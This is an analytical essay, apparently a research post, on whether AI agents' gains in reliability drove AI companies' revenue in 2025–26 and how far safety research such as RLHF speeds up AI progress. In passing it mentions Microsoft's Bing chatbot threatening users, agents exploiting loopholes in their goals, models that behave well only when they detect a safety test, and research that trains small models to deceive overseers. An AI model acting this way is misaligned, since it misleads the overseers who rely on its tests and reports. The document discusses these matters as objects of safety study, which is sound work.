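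The formula ignores that agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, see it crash and try something else. If an agent makes an error on 2 percent of steps but repairs half of the errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 1 percent, and it completes 82 percent of the 20-step tasks instead of 67 percent. This works only if the agent can do the step right at least sometimes. *LEAD* (2026) finds that when a model is consistently wrong about a single step, the whole task fails, and a majority vote over many attempts does not help.

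### From fewer failures to more sales

Customers will not delegate a task if the agent fails too often. Suppose success saves a firm $100, failure costs it $100 in repairs and delays, and every attempt costs $5 for the agent and $20 for an employee's time to check the work. With success rate p, the firm gains an average of 200p – 125 dollars per task, so it loses money if the success rate is below 62.5 percent. It gains about $9 per task at 67 percent and about $39 at 82 percent. Raising the success rate of each step by one percentage point therefore makes the agent about four times as valuable to the firm. But the AI company still collects $5 per task, so it earns more only if the firm delegates more tasks or accepts a higher price.

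In this example, checking costs four times as much as the agent, so a customer would save a lot by checking less. If the agent could flag its doubtful results, the employee could skip checking the others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents' stated confidence separates their successes from their failures. Recent models had improved at this on customer-service tasks but not noticeably on general research tasks.

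When AI work needs less checking, a firm can also buy more of it, because reviewers have limited time. AAIF, a foundation for AI-agent software, reports that a team at the company A Place for Mom used agents to produce 3,478 proposed code changes in ten months and accepted 2,822. If review time limits how much such a team can use agents, halving the review time per change would let it buy about twice as much agent work.

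But fewer retries can reduce sales. A customer who repeats a task until it works needs 1.50 attempts on average at a 67 percent success rate and 1.22 at 82 percent. A company that charges by usage therefore earns 18 percent less for each completed task. For the customer, this works like a price cut and encourages more use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that a 1 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If it raises use by 1.1 percent, the extra use slightly more than offsets the lower sales per task, and revenue rises by about 2 percent. A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions collects the same fee and uses less compute for each task. When chips are scarce, as they were at Anthropic in 2026, either kind of company can use the freed chips to serve other customers.

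Regulated buyers such as banks and hospitals may buy nothing until an agent meets a fixed standard, so revenue from them could arrive in jumps. For comparison, aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which would concern a bank more than a programmer. But reliability alone may not win these buyers. Mowshowitz lists the Fable model's retention of customer data among Anthropic's problems in its slow third quarter.

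Poor reliability can also drive away existing customers. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes, all of which the company had reversed or fixed by 20 April. One change contained a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from a session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the models were not at fault.

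This is close to a test of reliability alone, because the same models were doing the same kind of work less dependably. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). In *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird*, Maio describes switching to OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, partly because Anthropic had shown it could quietly change how the product behaved. Yet Anthropic's run rate rose from $19 billion in March to $30 billion in April, by VentureBeat's figures. The faults may have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, but new sales were much larger.

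### The coding-agent surge

The strongest case that better reliability adds to revenue is the growth in coding-agent revenue that You and Bye link to agents crossing a threshold around the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They do not say whether agents crossed it by doing new things or by failing less often.

Programmers who used the agents described gains in both reliability and capability. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, says agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" that month, so he no longer had to spend most of his time fixing their mistakes. This describes reliability, but in January he had written of an "invisible capability line" beyond which much harder coding problems became possible. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought coding agents basically didn't work before December and credited the change to higher quality,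 coherence over long tasks and tenacity.

By February 2026, Claude Code's run rate was over $2.5 billion, and Anthropic said that both this figure and the number of weekly users had at least doubled since the start of the year. Revenue per user therefore may not have changed much. Most of the growth seems to have come from new users, though existing users could have spent more while new ones spent little. Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that whole companies moved to Claude Code that winter.

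Claude Code accounted for only about a quarter, or somewhat more, of the growth in Anthropic's run rate in those weeks. VentureBeat calls the company's growth largely a single-product story, which is plausible only if one also counts the coding tools that other firms build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through its direct-access service, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

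### Did the models become more reliable?

METR's time horizons are one way to separate the two kinds of progress. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80 percent of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both.

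| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

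The ratio shows no clear trend, though it would fall if models were becoming more reliable relative to what they can sometimes do. METR says the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. However, the individual figures are imprecise. The 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5, for example, could be anywhere from 21 to 105 minutes.

A steady ratio does not mean that customers saw no improvement. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

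success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The ratio between the horizons is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on β. For Opus 4.5, β is about 0.77, and the predicted success rate on a one-hour task is 77 percent. If h doubles and β stays the same, that rate rises to 85 percent. A customer with nothing but one-hour tasks would see a third fewer failures and call the new model more reliable, even though the ratio had not moved.

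How much revenue to credit to reliability therefore depends on whether we count any drop in failures on a fixed task, or only gains beyond those that usually come with longer horizons. The first measure is closer to what a customer pays for. By that measure, almost every capable new model is also more reliable, at least on tasks the old model could sometimes do.

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability directly in 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times each, and repeated them with reworded instructions and deliberate faults. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, rising moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. The newest models broke rules less often and gave more accurate estimates of their chances of success, but they remained inconsistent from one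 run to the next. Small models were often as consistent as large ones.

Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p – 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. A task the model always fails scores 1, the same as one it always completes. If a new model raises the success rate on a task from 0 to 50 percent, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, although the customer is better off. If the next model reaches 90 percent, consistency is 0.64, still lower than at the start. So if each new model begins to succeed at harder tasks, average consistency can stay flat even while the models become more dependable on older ones. Also, neither set of tasks was mainly about programming, which brought in most of the new revenue.

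Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's employees had to intervene in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and success on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 customer sessions. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 percent in October 2025 to 19 percent in April 2026, and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27 percent. Less fixing suggests better reliability, although people may have written some of the broken code themselves, and the share may have fallen partly because writing and data analysis took up more of the sessions by April.

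The longest stretches of work that Claude Code did without stopping nearly doubled from October to January, but they grew smoothly rather than jumping with each release. Anthropic suggests that users were gradually learning to trust the agent. New users let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had done 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. If trust builds this slowly, some of the revenue from a reliability gain arrives months later, when people may credit it to a newer model.

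### What customers pay for

Customers have paid much more for models that perform modestly better. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from the marketplace OpenRouter, where closed models (those that only their developers or partners run) handled about 80 percent of the text from May to September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens, or pieces of text, while open models that performed about 90 percent as well cost $0.23. Paying eight times as much for the better performance makes sense if failures are expensive.

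By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers had 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, though their total use was still growing. If the price gap had stayed the same and open models had handled all the other traffic, those developers would still have received about 70 percent of the money. Perhaps customers had moved routine work to cheap models and kept the expensive ones for work where errors matter more. But OpenRouter's figures can't separate reliability from other advantages. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of its traffic, concludes that many users pay extra for "quality, capabilities, or stability", but doesn't separate the three.

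Studies of demand have mostly measured capability, because benchmark scores are easy to get. Caoui (2025) used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate how much better off users became between 2024 and 2025, and attributed 61 percent of the average user's gain to more intelligent models. Such comparisons don't show whether a model would have answered as well the next day. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines why customers stay with a model when switching seems easy, and leaves open whether they value some quality that benchmarks miss. That quality could be reliability, but it could also be speed or a familiar style.

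### Selling agents that often fail

Revenue has also multiplied while failures remained common. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent produced work as good as a human professional's on only 2.5 percent of real freelance projects. Yet Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Even in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, only about 30 percent of sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Many others may have succeeded without such evidence, and about 90 percent achieved at least part of what the user wanted.

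Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, but the index combines capability and reliability in one number. The score could mean that the model always completes the same 41.3 percent of the projects, or that it has a 41.3 percent chance of completing each one. If the model tried every project five times, it would succeed all five times on 41.3 percent of them in the first case and 1.2 percent in the second.

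Customers could put up with failure in coding because they could detect it easily. Haldar points out in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that a program either works or doesn't, and that the programmer finds out by running it. If a good automatic test detects each failure and the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 67 percent of the time will succeed within three attempts 96 percent of the time. Willison gives the example of Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, who had an agent run about 120 experiments on software with 974 tests. The tests caught the mistakes, so the agent could fail many times and keep going.

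In fields like this, customers can pay for extra compute to get more reliable results, so the AI company sells more usage. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants are widely used "despite imperfect reliability" because people review the output before it takes effect. An assistant that unpredictably fails one time in ten can be useful with that review, but few firms would let it send refunds to customers by itself.

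The coding surge may therefore understate how much revenue better reliability could add in other fields. Lawyers and accountants have no quick test for a wrong clause or a misread invoice, so each failure takes more work to find than in coding. Better reliability could open these markets, but they had contributed little to the growth in agent revenue by early 2026.

### Reliability's share of the growth

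No published data isolate reliability's contribution to revenue, so any figure is a judgement. Better reliability plausibly accounts for 10 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue growth between the end of 2025 and April 2026, with a central estimate of 25 percent. These figures include reliability gains that came with greater capability.

The run rate rose 3.3-fold over that period. If reliability accounted for a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, it multiplied revenue by about 1.35, and without it the April run rate would have been about $22 billion instead of $30 billion. If reliability's share was 10 percent, the run rate without it would have been $27 billion, and if its share was 50 percent, $16 billion.

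The low end reflects the small gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured and the other reasons people might have signed up, such as better software around the model, news coverage and advice from coworkers. The high end gives more weight to the programmers who said that fewer mistakes changed their minds, and to the drop in time spent fixing code. A share above half is hard to defend, because the tasks also became more valuable and coding tools needed reliability less than most products do.

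AI companies could narrow this range with records they already have. A company could take a sample of customer tasks from before the surge, with permission, and run each one 20 times on the old model and 20 times on the new one. Tasks that went from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding would show new capability, and tasks that went from sometimes succeeding to nearly always succeeding would show better reliability. The company could then check whether spending rose more among customers whose work was mostly the first kind of task or mostly the second.

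Anthropic could also use the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 to test how reliability affects revenue. According to Anthropic's account, which Willison quotes, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic could compare cancellations between people who often returned to old sessions and people who rarely did, after allowing for any difference between the groups before 26 March. It could also compare them with customers who used the models directly, without Claude Code, because none of the three changes that caused the faults affected those customers.

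A randomised trial would measure the effect of reliability on revenue more cleanly. A company could give some customers an extra automatic check that catches errors but adds no new abilities, keep the model and price the same for everyone, and compare spending after six months. Customers with the check might at first buy less because they no longer had to repeat failed work, so the company would need to count completed tasks and cancellations as well as usage.

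## How much does safety research speed up the loop?

Safety research speeds up the loop only through product improvements that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The best-known argument about the size of this effect was in 2023 between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who both worry about dangerous AI. They disagreed about the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety technique that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

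### Training on human feedback

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions more reliably. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People then compared pairs of answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to give the preferred answer a higher score. A two-point difference in score corresponds to a predicted chance of about 88 percent that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers with high scores.

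Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. He expected that keeping AI safe would require people to judge what AI systems do, perhaps with AI help, and to train the systems on those judgments. Most researchers he talked to thought this would be too expensive. He wanted to show that a simple version worked, so that people could study where it failed and build better ones, such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

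### What made ChatGPT succeed

GPT-3 was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to You and Bye. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which he guessed had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also noted that no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the well over a year between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

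Christiano replied that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in other ways. It was a free conversational assistant for the general public, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a tool for software developers. The underlying model had also improved, and few people had noticed. He thought that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have caused much the same excitement, and that the public would have realized what the technology could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

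OpenAI sold developers one version of its model trained with supervised fine-tuning and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the later one was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. It also released the later one only days before ChatGPT, so nobody can tell how much attention it would have attracted by itself.

Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself more than earlier models that also lacked RLHF. The chatbot could also search the web, so users could influence its answers by publishing pages for it to find.

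Neither comparison isolates RLHF. A fair test would have compared the same model with and without RLHF, using the same free chat window and equal effort on the training data. Christiano seems right that free access and an easy interface explain much of the early excitement. But Habryka had a good point about bad answers, which matter more to a large company than average quality does. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, likewise credits RLHF with making ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, a change that users, governments and the media considered a major improvement.

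### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too high for ChatGPT, partly because he assumed a much smaller total for AI investment. Habryka guessed that the total in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He thought it could vary by half from year to year, and that half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, came from the success or failure of products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 percent of that amount, which Habryka found reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

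Adding $10 billion increases that total by 2 to 5 percent, an estimate Christiano accepted. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring forward by one to two weeks the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He put the effect at less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

Simple arithmetic gives similar answers. If compute triples every year, it grows by about 0.3 percent a day, so a company with 2 to 5 percent more compute is 7 to 16 days ahead. If the company spends 2 to 5 percent more on compute for only one year, it is 4 to 11 days ahead at the end of that year, and the lead then shrinks by about two-thirds a year.

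Habryka multiplied the estimated harm by 3 to 5, because he thought the money that ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment. That turns 1 to 2 weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. His own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Christiano estimated that the delay would have been 1 to 4 weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

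The multiplier is more defensible than it may look. Very little of the $200 billion to $500 billion was spent on compute to develop the most advanced models. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, so even a tenth of ChatGPT's $10 billion, or $1 billion, would have made a large difference to a company that size.

These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of its impact, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. Their numbers differ partly because Habryka was estimating the effect of a product and Christiano was estimating the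 effect of one researcher's work. Both are guesses, and there seems to be no independent estimate of how much investment ChatGPT caused.

### Would someone else have done the work?

Christiano thought that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, since it became more valuable as models improved. He also thought that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see examples of RLHF teams at companies that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced.

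He also remembered safety researchers saying that nobody else was likely to do their work on RLHF. If they were right, they deserved credit for both its safety benefits and its commercial effects, but if companies would have done the same work a year later, the researchers had only brought both forward by a year. Christiano accepted this but pointed out that most scientific work has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that a year's head start on a safety problem can matter a lot.

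That head start was less useful than Christiano had hoped. He had expected RLHF to lead quickly to work on debate and similar methods, but those needed models roughly a hundred times larger than the ones he had planned to use. He conceded that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked with smaller models.

By 2026, companies had much stronger commercial reasons to do this kind of work than in 2017. Anthropic loses customers when its coding agent becomes unreliable, so it would fix most such faults even if nobody on its staff cared about long-term safety. An outside researcher who prevents an ordinary coding error today probably brings the fix forward by weeks or months. A researcher who solves a problem that customers have not yet noticed may bring the solution forward by years, but that solution earns less revenue in the meantime.

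### Would slower spending catch up later?

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would not have slowed AI for long. People would have underestimated language models for a few more years, then noticed how capable they were and increased spending abruptly. He would rather the training run that first produces transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company that has spent less beforehand can scale up faster. In his view, most useful safety research has to wait for models that are close to being dangerous. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

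The revenue loop supports part of this argument. If the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is 0.6 and compute triples every year, a company that falls slightly behind its usual path closes half of the gap in about 11 months with a pass-through of 0.5, or 19 months with a pass-through of 1. But the loop by itself only shrinks the gap. Compute would end up higher than it would have been without the delay only if investors reacted more strongly to the later surprise than they would have to steady progress, which is possible.

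Catching up was also easier when Christiano worked at OpenAI. The largest training runs then used a tiny fraction of the world's chips, so a company with more money could quickly rent what it needed. Chips were much scarcer in 2026, so a year of lower orders might delay compute for several years.

### An estimate for the revenue of 2026

The debate about ChatGPT concerned a single surprise, but safety research also makes products slightly better every year. For a rough estimate, suppose that the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grows from $100 billion to $300 billion in one year, and that better reliability explains 20 percent of the growth, slightly less than the central estimate for Anthropic's coding surge. Reliability then adds $40 billion. If safety-motivated researchers bring 5 percent of that forward, revenue is $300 billion instead of $298 billion, a gain of about 0.7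 percent.

Suppose also that compute triples every year. By Epoch AI's figures, this matches the growth in OpenAI's compute spending and is slower than Anthropic's. With an elasticity of 0.6, the two-equation model of the loop gives these results if the gain in revenue lasts forever:

- At a pass-through of 0.5, compute ends up about 0.5 percent higher, which saves 1.6 days.
- At a pass-through of 1, compute ends up about 1.7 percent higher, which saves 5.6 days.

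Both figures are upper limits for the assumed inputs, because the researchers only made the gain happen sooner. If someone else would have made the same improvements a year later, compute is at most 0.9 or 2.0 days ahead of schedule. Three years after that, the lead is about two hours or half a day.

If the research continues every year and others always catch up after a year, revenue stays about 0.7 percent higher, and the total time saved gradually approaches 1.6 or 5.6 days. If nobody else would ever have made the improvements, each year's gain adds to the last, and the total after ten years is about 14 or 43 days. The time saved therefore depends heavily on whether companies would soon have done the safety researchers' work themselves.

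The next table changes one input at a time, with pass-through at 0.5 unless the row changes it.

| Input | Low value | High value | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reliability gains that safety researchers bring forward | 1% | 20% | 0.3–6.4 |
| Pass-through | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8–4.3 |
| Reliability's share of revenue growth | 10% | 50% | 0.8–4.0 |
| Elasticity of revenue with respect to compute | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2–2.0 |
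| Yearly growth in compute | 5-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.1–1.8 |

The safety researchers' share is the most important input and has the least evidence behind it. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, but only some of that work improves products, and product teams would have done part of it anyway. On the other hand, a single technique like RLHF can have an effect far out of proportion to the compute it uses.

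The elasticity matters little at a pass-through of 0.5, but at a pass-through of 1, the time saved ranges from 2.8 to 22 days across the same elasticities. Safety research saves about an hour if every input takes its low value and about four months if every input takes its high value, though half of that four-month effect would take nearly four years to appear.

Two choices in the calculation also affect the result. First, it counts revenue growth in dollars. Using a logarithmic scale would raise the gain in revenue from 0.7 to 1.1 percent and the time saved to 2.6 or 9.1 days. Second, it measures the time until a company has a given amount of compute. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless, a given capability arrives only about half as many days sooner, because compute drives half of progress.

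Published safety research can help every developer at once. Better products then win fewer customers from rivals, and some of the developers depend less on AI revenue. If the elasticity is 0.2 and the pass-through is 0.35, which is the rough central figure for the five largest developers, the saving is 0.8 days.

Christiano's rule of thumb, which does not depend on revenue, is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored any effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, or less than four days a year. He estimates that the same number of extra people working on capabilities would speed it up by about 3 percent. The revenue estimate is about the same size as his figure for safety research, but it rests on quite different guesses.

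### When safety work makes a release possible

The estimate assumes that slightly better reliability brings in slightly more revenue. But whether a company releases a model at all could also depend on safety research, in which case the research could affect revenue much more.

Suppose a company will release a model only if it estimates the chance of a disaster at below 1 percent, while the public would accept no more than 0.01 percent. The company estimates the risk at 2 percent and holds the model back. Safety research then lowers the risk to 0.5 percent, so the company releases the model and exposes the public to a risk it would otherwise have avoided. If the company had been willing to release the model at 2 percent, the same research would have cut the risk by three-quarters. The danger is greatest when a model seems safe in ordinary use and fails only once it becomes much more capable,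 because customers and managers see no smaller failures that might make them cautious.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow a release until it is solved. Dai argues that solving such a problem brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders do not understand. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems may do more harm than good, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it.

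Dai's argument depends on leaders stopping for problems they can see. One reader doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release flawed models anyway, fixing the flaws makes those models safer but doesn't bring their release forward much. But companies' behaviour is mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both said safety concerns may slow them down.

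If a company withholds a model, the revenue at stake can be large. Suppose the model would raise revenue by 20 percent and safety research lets the company release it three months sooner. At the end of those three months, compute is about 8 days ahead at a pass-through of 0.5 and 16 days ahead at 1. These figures may be too high, because investors might not respond to a gain they knew was only a matter of timing. Still, one early release could matter more than years of small improvements.

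Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, accepts that people are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, but he calls this a very small effect compared with direct work on capabilities. He also thinks the objection would count against warning people about AI's dangers, because even warnings draw attention and money to the technology. The ordinary revenue estimate supports his view that the effect is small. It could be larger when a company is withholding a model, because safety research could then remove the only obstacle to selling a product the company has already paid to develop.

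### Slowing the company that adopts it

Safety research can also reduce a company's revenue. The 2026 essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of catastrophe) argues that cautious companies adopt new safeguards voluntarily while reckless ones ignore them. The safeguards take compute and time, and a cautious company may also turn down profitable contracts. Investors then move their money to its rivals, whose better models attract more investment. The essay concludes that safety research without regulation could put a more reckless company in the lead, and recommends more spending on policy work.

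The essay's main example is Anthropic, which the US government designated a supply chain risk, stopping federal contractors from using its products. But Anthropic's revenue and funding then grew faster than OpenAI's for much of 2026. The essay calls the claim that caution slows companies down perhaps its weakest premise. One reason to doubt the claim is that safeguards can pay for themselves if they also make a product more reliable by preventing errors, although those that only block dangerous requests are more likely to cost money.

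Nielsen makes almost the opposite argument, that safety research does too much to help the companies that adopt it. He describes alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as safety that the market supplies because it makes products acceptable to customers and governments. He thinks the main danger is the power that very capable AI gives to anyone who uses it, including people who want to build weapons, and that making a system follow its user's wishes does not remove that danger. He fears that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or a similar disaster more likely.

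Nielsen does not estimate how much alignment work speeds up AI. If the effect through revenue is a few days, that speedup alone cannot support a conclusion as strong as his, especially if the same work prevents some accidents. His case is stronger if it also includes the companies that safety-minded people have built. Christiano thinks these people's involvement in training large language models, including GPT-3, probably accelerated AI more than RLHF did. But that was deliberate work on capabilities, and avoiding RLHF would not have prevented it.

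### Which safety work has little commercial effect?

Hendrycks recommends research that improves safety without improving general abilities, such as reasoning, planning or the accuracy of predictions. He divides truthfulness into accuracy, which is a general ability, and calibration and honesty, which he counts as safety goals. Accuracy means having correct beliefs, calibration means stating them with the right degree of confidence, and honesty means reporting them as the model represents them internally. He also knows of no leading model that became more accurate because of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

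Christiano objects that customers pay for more than general abilities. Companies hesitate to deploy a model that confidently states falsehoods, so research on honesty or calibration could bring in a lot of revenue even if test scores stayed the same. For the revenue loop, what customers will pay for is a better standard than test scores, since customers also pay for having less to check. Christiano adds that a project that makes a lot of progress on safety and slightly speeds up AI may be better than one that does little of either, so he does not conclude that researchers should avoid such work.

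By that standard, theoretical work has the smallest commercial effect. Research on how very advanced agents might reason, or on how many AI systems might fail together, does not improve any product sold today. Companies have little reason to pay for it, so an outside researcher who does it is also less likely to duplicate company work. But nobody can easily check whether the theory will apply to future systems.

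Some experimental work also earns little. Researchers can train a small model to deceive its overseers, then study how the deception arises and which tests reveal it. They can also try to stop models from recognising safety tests, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test gives false reassurance. Customers wouldn't directly notice the results of either, though a company with better tests could decide that a withheld model was ready for release. An impressive score on a capability test, by contrast, may attract investors.

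The safety research most likely to add revenue makes agents better at following instructions, less likely to exploit loopholes in their goals, or less prone to mistakes in long tasks. Companies already have strong reasons to do this work, which limits how much of the extra revenue is due to safety researchers. Automatic monitoring of agents is harder to classify because it may catch dangerous behaviour but can also lead a bank to decide that it no longer needs an employee to approve every transaction.

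In 2026, safety researchers have been debating a newer proposal to make AI systems better at philosophy and other conceptual reasoning so that they can help with alignment research. Supporters say that skill in moral philosophy would do little for commercial AI research, and that companies already spend so much on general abilities that a few outsiders would add little. Critics reply that current systems are bad at alignment research and AI research for some of the same reasons, including poor judgment on questions with no checkable answer. Training on a dataset of philosophers' discussions would probably attract few subscribers, but a general method for training good judgment on such questions would also help with legal and financial work, where reliable agents could earn a great deal.
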